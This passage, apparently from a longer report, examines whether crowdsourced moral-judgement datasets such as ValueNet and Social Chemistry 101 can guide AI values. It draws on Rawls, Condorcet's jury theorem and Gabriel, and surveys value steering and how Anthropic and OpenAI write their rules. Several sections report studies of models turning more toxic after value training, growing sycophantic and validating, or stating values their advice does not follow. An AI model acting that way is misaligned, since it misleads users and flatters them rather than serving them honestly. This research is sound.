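For Rawls, a competent judge needs only normal intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world, but must know the facts of the case. Competent judges look for reasons on both sides, allow for their own biases and imagine each interest at stake as if it were their own. Rawls refuses to define competence by race, class or the opinions a person holds. Many crowdworkers may be competent in this sense, but those who labelled these datasets were not tested for it. Rawls also sets seven conditions for the judgements, which the labels in Social Chemistry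 101 only partly meet.

| Rawls's condition on a judgement | Labels in Social Chemistry 101 |
|---|---|
| The judge need not fear its consequences | Largely met |
| The judge does not stand to gain from it | Largely met, because workers have no stake in the situations |
| It concerns a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | Partly met, because many situations are real but workers rate a general action |
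| It follows a careful inquiry in which all sides have had a hearing | Not met, because workers see one sentence |
| The judge feels certain of it | Not recorded |
| Competent judges agree on similar cases, at different times | Mostly unknown, because one worker judged most of the rules |
| The judge did not reach it by systematically applying principles | Doubtful, because workers transcribe the judgement in a written rule |

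The last condition prevents circular reasoning, because judgements that people reach by applying a principle cannot independently support it. Rawls allows judges to use common-sense rules, such as keeping promises.

The condition on agreement resembles ValueNet's removal of scenarios on which workers disagreed. But Rawls sets disputed judgements aside only while looking for principles, then tests whether those principles can settle disputes in a way that nearly all competent judges accept. Dataset makers who drop disputed scenarios usually don't return to them.

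Rawls also wanted principles that an ordinary person could understand and apply. Delphi reproduces judgements through a network with 11 billion parameters, so people have no principle to examine. Rawls held that a good principle should win acceptance after free discussion and sometimes lead people to withdraw a judgement. For example, people often blame others for traits they could not have changed, but may stop when they notice that this conflicts with a principle they accept. Jiang and colleagues write that Rawls added correction by principles later, but his 1951 paper already included the idea that a principle can lead people to withdraw a judgement.

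His later method, reflective equilibrium, develops the idea. A person adjusts their principles and judgements until the two agree, ideally after considering every serious argument for and against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes versions that use survey data or interviews as well as the philosopher's own judgements. Baderin's 2017 paper of the same name argues that the public's judgements about cases are better material for the method than philosophers', because principled commitments influence them less.

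Data like the Norm Bank is probably best used as evidence by someone trying to work out sound principles, who could still reject some of the judgements it records. The resulting principles could still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who start from different judgements may reach different reflective equilibria. One study also found that the order and wording of cases influenced even professional philosophers, and that reflection did not reduce the effect.

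### If there are moral facts

How strong the labels are as evidence depends partly on what moral judgements are about. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, a large number of imperfect judges might be a good guide to them. The French mathematician Condorcet gave a formal reason to expect this in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that his theorem concerns a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that the judges are competent, meaning that each is more likely than not to be right, and independent, meaning that one judge's error does not make another's more likely.

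If each of 101 judges has a probability *p* of being right, the probability that at least 51 of them are right is

P = Σₖ C(101, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from 101. The result depends heavily on whether *p* is above or below one half.

| Each judge's chance of being right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
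|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 51% | 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 40% | 35% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

If judges are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Nobody can measure how often people are right about moral questions without already knowing the right answers. People's apparent reliability on simple cases is not evidence about hard ones.

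The Norm Bank's 1.7 million entries also record judgements on many different questions, rather than votes on one. Training pools similar cases to some extent, so Delphi's verdict on a new lie partly reflects many workers' judgements about other lies. How closely this resembles a vote depends on which cases the model treats as similar.

Assuming independence is an even bigger problem, because people in the same society grow up with many of the same prejudices. Suppose that on 80% of questions each judge has a 70% chance of being right, while on the other 20% a common prejudice reduces that chance to 20%. Judges are right 60% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60). But a majority of 101 judges will be right on practically all of the first group of questions and wrong on practically all of the second, so its overall accuracy will be about 80%, and adding more judges will not raise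 it above that.

In this example, agreement among judges does not help to find their errors. On the questions that mislead them, 80% of judges give the same wrong answer, while on the others 70% give the same right one. ValueNet keeps items on which at least three of four workers agree, so it would keep 85% of the misleading questions and 74% of the others.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. The example shows how this tension can arise. Once we know which kind of question the judges face, their remaining errors are plausibly independent, but the judges are no longer competent on the misleading questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann also think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified assumptions.

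Someone who believes in moral facts can still use labels as evidence, but has reason to want them to come from judges who meet Rawls's conditions. Judges who know the facts, hear all sides and correct for their own biases should be right more often and share fewer errors. Consulting people from societies with different prejudices would also help, as long as they do not all have the same interest in the outcome.

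### If morality depends on a group or an ideal observer

Relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some group. This view seems to suit value datasets much better, because a survey of a group's members is direct evidence of its standards. Relativism also makes some of Delphi's errors easy to describe. Its verdict on eating with the left hand in India is "it is normal", although many people there consider it unclean. A relativist can say that this verdict is wrong even if the crowdworkers were right about American manners.

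Besides the labels, a developer would still need to know which group's standards apply, which is unclear when an American company's chatbot advises a user in India about a colleague in France. The developer would also have to update the data as the standards changed. And a group's standards may differ from its members' first reactions. When Jiang and colleagues changed "have the right" to "should have the right", most of the failures disappeared, which suggests that the same data contained both a prejudice and an ideal that conflicts with it. A relativist needs to explain which of the two is the group's real standard.

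Even then, the developer would only know what is right by that group's standards. If a group approves of beating children, relativism does not imply that a foreign company must build a chatbot that recommends it, because the standards of the company's own society may forbid building one.

According to a third view, right actions are those that an ideal observer, someone fully informed and impartial, would approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces related ideas to David Hume, who thought that people make moral judgements by imaginatively setting aside their own interests and considering the effects on everyone. Later philosophers used such impartial standpoints to justify moral principles as well as to explain people's judgements.

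On this view, a label matters only as a clue to what the annotator would think with more knowledge and less bias. An annotator judging the parent who read a daughter's diary does not know what the parent feared or how the daughter felt. Researchers could get closer to an informed judgment by giving annotators both people's accounts, letting them discuss the case and asking them again later. The change between their first and final answers would be useful evidence, which datasets of single quick answers do not contain. But the researchers would have to decide which facts and arguments to present, and no annotator would be fully informed.

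Other philosophers think that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe facts of any kind. If they are right, the labels are evidence of what annotators favour or oppose. That is useful, but a developer would still have to decide whose attitudes to act on when they conflict.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Developers cannot wait for philosophers to settle which of these views is correct, and Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that they do not have to. He sees the central challenge for theorists as finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than identifying the true moral principles.

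On Gabriel's view, a developer needs to find out what terms people who judge differently could all accept, whereas the fifth premise concerns what most people judge right. He explores three ways to look for such terms. One is to seek principles that people with different religions and philosophies already support for their own reasons, with human rights as a likely candidate. Another is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. The third is to combine people's views using social choice methods, which brings back the problem of choosing a rule.

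Asking people to judge a case without knowing which person in it they would be works well when a user wants a chatbot's help reading a partner's private messages. The people asked would have to consider both the user's worry about being deceived and the partner's loss of privacy. A poll of users would mostly reach people who imagine themselves as the user.

Fairness is a moral idea, so the proposal does not avoid moral commitments. Someone who believes that a religious law binds everyone may see no reason to compromise with people who reject it. Gabriel can reply that people who disagree deeply still have to live with the same systems, and that fairness is less demanding than accepting another group's morality. This reply is persuasive to the many people who already want to live with others on fair terms, but not everyone does.

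Gabriel and Keeling developed the approach in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which presents alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Rawls's 1951 paper shows what that could involve. It treats each person's interest as a claim that deserves satisfaction unless it interferes with someone else's. When two claims conflict, it requires trying to satisfy both before sacrificing either. In the case of the messages, a chatbot might refuse to help the user read them but offer to help prepare for a frank conversation. Even if most people in a survey approved of snooping, the user's claim would be no stronger, because for Rawls its strength depends on the needs and wishes at stake.

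Value data could help here by showing what different people care about and which principles they would accept, though ValueNet's labels record neither.

Even if people agreed on principles, someone would still have to judge how to apply them. Two annotators could agree that a chatbot should respect privacy and prevent harm, but disagree about whether a frightened parent may read a daughter's diary. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that the stated principles conflict, or favour neither of the two replies being compared, in a substantial part of the data used to train chatbots. Annotators then have to choose. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares these annotators with judges and argues that current methods give them too much discretion with too little scrutiny.

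## What happens when developers use value data

Suppose a company that makes a chatbot for parents has thousands of labels on scenarios like the one about the daughter's diary. It could use them in several ways, which rely on different premises. It could check how often the chatbot's advice appeals to security, or let a parent ask for advice that puts trust within the family first. It could also train the chatbot to judge each case as most annotators did, or show the annotators' answers to the staff who write the chatbot's rules on privacy.

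| Use | What the company has to assume |
|---|---|
| Measuring which values a text or model expresses | The labels record how people apply value words (the weak form of premise 1), and combining them loses little of that (premise 2) |
| Steering a model toward a chosen value profile | The same, and that whoever picks the profile is entitled to. A profile for a whole group also needs premises 3 and 4 |
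| Training a model on combined judgements | All five premises |
| Informing the people who write its rules | The answers show what respondents think (premise 1), and the writers know who the respondents were. Premises 2, 4 and 5 are unnecessary, because the writers can read conflicting answers and reject some of them |

### Measuring the values a model expresses

AI companies already measure values in their models' answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 300,000 real conversations for *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026). An earlier Anthropic study had found more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's answers, too many to reason about, so the researchers compressed them into four axes. One axis might run from emotional warmth to rigour. The company can then see whether a new model is warmer than the last, or warmer in one language than in another, but the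 measurement doesn't show whether it should be warmer.

The measurements can be unreliable, however. Kim and colleagues had several language models rate 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values, from -10 to +10. The highest and lowest ratings of the same text were 7.1 points apart on average, and the models' ratings differed in sign 48% of the time. Rewording the prompt changed a rating by 3.6 points. When the models ranked the texts instead, the gap shrank to 2.8 points and their signs differed 29% of the time. A company that scores its chatbot with one model and one prompt could therefore easily mistake a quirk of the scoring for a change in the chatbot's values.

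*Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that language models' answers also vary when researchers repeat a question, so a distribution describes their values better than a single score does. The answers of advanced models still cluster around an idealised core. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models may state socially desirable values and then give advice that doesn't follow them. The paper warns that automated audits could create a false sense of safety if they replace human oversight. Schwartz's questionnaire is easy to give to a chatbot, but the chatbot's advice to actual parents is better evidence of how it behaves.

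### Steering with VALUEFLOW

Kim and colleagues built a system called VALUEFLOW to infer a value profile from a person's or group's texts, steer a model toward it and check the result. They used six datasets. ValueNet and Touché23-ValueEval supplied texts for Schwartz's values, and ValuePrism supplied them for rights and duties. Social Chemistry 101 and two others, Denevil and MFRC, covered Moral Foundations Theory, which explains moral judgement by a few basic concerns such as care and fairness. The method works as follows:

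1. Relabel the texts. Each theory forms a tree that runs from broad categories to narrow ones. At each branch, seven language models vote on where a text belongs. A category wins if at least five models choose it or if it leads by at least two votes. Otherwise the models vote again with "neutral" as an option, and people settle the cases that remain.
2. Build a shared value space. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, learns to place texts close together if they support or oppose the same value. It then learns to connect the theories through 274 situations that they share, such as helping others.
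3. Score the strength of each value. Language models compare texts, mostly in pairs, and judge which one supports the value more. A statistical model, which for pairs has the same form as the one behind reward models, converts these comparisons into scores from -10 to +10.
4. Steer. A prompt tells a model to answer as someone who, for instance, strongly values benevolence, or shows it sample texts of the desired strength.
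5. Check the answer. Another model ranks it among five texts with known scores, and repeats this with two further sets.

The crowdworkers who labelled ValueNet have little influence on the result. Their labels help to select texts, but language models place each text in the tree and score how strongly it expresses a value. Three of the seven models' votes are enough to assign a category if the other four all go to different ones. Kim and colleagues checked the scores against ratings from 25 people, which differed from the scores by 1.4 points on average. The scores also matched people's judgments on 85.3% of pairs.

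Kim and colleagues use the shared space to help construct profiles and use prompts to steer the model's answers. Steering through embeddings or the model's internal activity gave them only limited control.

The study tested ten models available in 2025 on 500 prompts, with 32 values and four target strengths. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 shifted most, and prompts could push them well away from benevolence and universalism. Phi-4 and Claude-4 hardly moved when told to reject such values. Conformity was hard to change in either direction, and hedonism was easier to raise than to lower. Endorsement of security mostly fell because it was already high and had little room to rise.

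Steering several values at once was less precise. Two similar values rose roughly in proportion to their targets, but opposed values interfered with each other. When a prompt assigned different strengths to five values, the answer largely reflected the one the model was meant to value strongly. The values it was meant to reject mostly became weaker in the answer instead of being opposed. This is a serious limitation for reproducing someone's value priorities. A chatbot steered toward Ben's profile might reflect his benevolence but miss the weight he gives to security, which would matter if his brother were planning something dangerous.

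Profiles still helped models predict how different groups of Americans answered opinion polls. Kim and colleagues built profiles for 22 groups from 5% of the data and compared them with prompts that only named the group. The profiles raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model, but the results were uneven. GLM-4's accuracy rose from 48.9% to 60.4% for racial groups but fell from 62.5% to 58.7% for regional ones.

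A group profile combines the judgements of many people. If a company gave every Catholic user the average Catholic's profile, it would impose that average on Catholics who differ from it. Users who set their own profiles avoid this, but they may choose values that harm other people.

### Tuning models to value profiles

Steering can also cause unintended harm. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained 154 versions of Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, on different value profiles. Fourteen profiles were extreme, with one value or one of Schwartz's higher-order groups rated 6 and everything else rated 1. The other 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey, but the team chose the ten people closest to each extreme, so they were not typical Europeans.

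Choi and colleagues took their training texts from Touché23-ValueEval, not ValueNet. They used the method of *From Values to Opinions* to train each model, first to write arguments that fitted its profile and then to predict how far it would agree with statements about values. They compared these models with Llama-2 models trained on other material. In one test, the models continued 3,000 toxic openings, and in another they completed 17,700 sentences about people from disfavoured groups.

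| Model | Probability of toxic text | Negative about the group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 without extra training | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Trained to follow instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained to follow instructions (Dolly) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained to correct grammar | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Trained to summarise dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Value profile in the prompt, no training | 17.7% | 16.3% |
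| Trained on a value profile (average of 154) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

The models trained on value data produced the most toxic text by a wide margin, although the model trained on summaries was more negative about disfavoured groups. The training texts do not seem to be the cause of the toxicity, since an automatic classifier gave only five of more than 8,000 samples a toxicity score above 50%, and none above 70%.

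Choi and colleagues conclude that the models behave like people who hold the same values. Among the 154 models, for example, those that put more weight on hedonism tended to give more harmful answers about sexual content and physical harm, and psychologists have linked hedonism to delinquency and risk-taking. Models that put more weight on achievement tended to produce less hate speech. The researchers suggest that people who want success by social standards avoid behaviour that society condemns.

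This explanation is less convincing for other values. Models with more weight on power produced more hate speech but gave less help with deception, violence and terrorism. Choi and colleagues attribute the reduced help to the training data, in which arguments labelled with power are often in favour of preventing violence. If so, the models had learned what people argue when power is at stake, which differs from how people who value power behave. The labels in Touché23-ValueEval identify the values an argument appeals to, so this is a likely result of using them to imitate people. Universalism also fits the theory poorly, because it was among the values most closely tied to help with deception, and one would not expect that of people who care about everyone's welfare.

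The training itself may have caused much of the toxicity. Describing the same profiles in a prompt, without training, gave a toxicity rate of 17.7%, almost the same as the original model's. But prompting also matched the target profiles less closely than training did, so the comparison doesn't settle whether training was the cause. It also lacks a useful control, a model trained on the same arguments in random order of value.

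Whether value training makes a model more harmful depends on the test. On direct requests for harmful help, the value-trained models did slightly better than the original. GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, with 5 as the worst score. Models that prioritised universalism scored 3.43 on requests involving deception, compared with 3.51 for the original, and 3.50 on political campaigning, compared with 3.94.

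Telling models to disregard the value linked to a risk made them safer. This instruction lowered the universalist models' deception score to 2.69, compared with 2.91 for a general instruction to be safe. But in three newer models without value training, the general instruction worked better in seven of nine comparisons. Nobody tested an instruction to disregard an unrelated value, so the instruction may work partly by making models more cautious in general.

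*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) reports more favourable results on safety. It trained models on parts of existing preference datasets that expressed one of 15 values, and positive values made the models safer. But every value also made their language more human-like and made them more validating and sycophantic. Training on one value sometimes brought out others, including contrasting ones. A company that trains a chatbot for parents to be more caring might also make it too ready to tell them they were right to read the diary.

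### Calibrating predictions to groups of values

Developers who train a model on majority labels, as Delphi's did, rely on all five premises. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, try to avoid relying on the second by training on every answer and making the model's predictions reliable for each group of values.

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Average calibration can hide large errors. Suppose half the judgements of a collection of jokes are based on concern for free speech, and every joke is judged acceptable. The other half are based on concern for safety, and none is judged acceptable. A model that always predicts a 50% chance of "acceptable" is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong about both groups of judgements.

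Depending on the data, Parappan and Henao form groups by clustering the reasons given for the labels, by assigning the labels to Schwartz's ten values, or by using annotators' age, ethnicity and other characteristics. The first two methods group judgements rather than people, so one person's judgements can fall into different groups if they judge one case out of concern for safety and another out of concern for freedom. Each group has its own list of numbers, which the model adds to the numbers representing the text before predicting a label. Training penalises wrong predictions and any difference between a group's average prediction and the actual share of each answer in that group.

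On ValuePrism, with labels sorted by Schwartz's values, the method scored 0.89 on a measure of how well a model separates labels, where 0.5 is chance. Training on majority labels alone scored 0.72. Calibration improved even more. The slope of true frequencies plotted against the model's predictions, which should be 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.98.

These figures are weak evidence about disagreement between people, because GPT-4 wrote ValuePrism's labels. The value included in the input also gives away most of the answer. For a white lie, a model can largely predict the label from whether that value is honesty or a friend's well-being.

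A set of 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 60 people, is a better test. When raters were grouped by background, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.76. Accuracy in predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Knowing the group therefore helps with real disagreements, but less than the ValuePrism results suggest.

Parappan and Henao trained the model on groups based on written reasons and tested it on Schwartz's values. It was well calibrated for common values but not for those with few examples.

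For the diary, such a model might predict that people thinking of security would approve and people thinking of benevolence would not. These predictions are more informative than a majority label, and a company could show both to the parent. If the chatbot has to give one answer, the company still needs a rule for choosing between the predictions and a reason to follow that rule.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI write their rules

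The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI set out the behaviour they want in written documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its general-access models, and Anthropic calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers, so the company does not rely solely on human feedback.

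Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote the current version of Claude's constitution, and list several Claude models among its authors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen external reviewers they thank by name are Catholic clergy. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the constitution contains seven absolute prohibitions and at least fourteen other values, such as privacy and the rule of law, which it lists "in no particular order". Claude has to weigh these other values in each case. Like a value dataset, the constitution names many values without fixed weights, but it also explains the reasons behind them and tells the model to use judgement.

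OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, contains hard rules that nobody using the model can override, and defaults that users and other companies can change. A user can steer the model's tone or point of view, but cannot get help with making a bomb. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes and that staff from many departments approve the final version. It also argues that a more intelligent model would still need such rules, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make. That is a reason for people to choose the trade-offs, but it does not show that those people should be OpenAI's employees.

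### What public consultations changed

Both companies have asked outsiders for their views. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers favoured proposals with support across different opinion groups, turned them into a constitution and trained a test model on it. Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

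For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI takes this as broad support for the Spec, but points out that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

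OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points, for example that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the researcher could not have read the responses of a much larger group.

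OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase, a website about AI models, OpenAI held back mainly on political content tailored to particular audiences and on erotica for adults. OpenAI explains that participants judged single replies and did not have to consider wider effects, such as mass political manipulation. This is a fair reason not to treat their rankings as votes. But a company could use the same reasoning to set aside any preference it finds inconvenient, so it matters that OpenAI published the data and admitted to rejecting proposals.

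The process also served people with minority views less well. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not tell the company if it had misunderstood them.

Anthropic has more recently consulted people through conversations. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes meetings with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the meetings "might inform" the constitution, but gives no rule for combining what it hears. A participant told Scientific American that everyone at his meeting was interested in listening, but that it was unclear what they would do with the information.

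In one conversation, scholars of character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. This led to an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved much less often in several internal tests, though the company does not yet know whether the reminder helped or just the pause. A survey of approval would not have produced this idea. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also describes a much larger effort, a survey of 81,000 users across 159 countries about their hopes for AI. Many hoped to spend less time working, which is useful for designing products but not for deciding how a chatbot should weigh a parent's fear against a daughter's privacy.

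In all these cases, the company chose whom to ask and had the final say. Its staff don't need to believe that the majority is right or that every disagreement is a mistake, so they assume less than a developer who trains directly on combined labels. But they have to defend the rules as their own decisions.

Neither company mentions training on labels like ValueNet's when it describes how it uses its document. They may still use such data, since OpenAI states that the Model Spec leaves out many details of its training.
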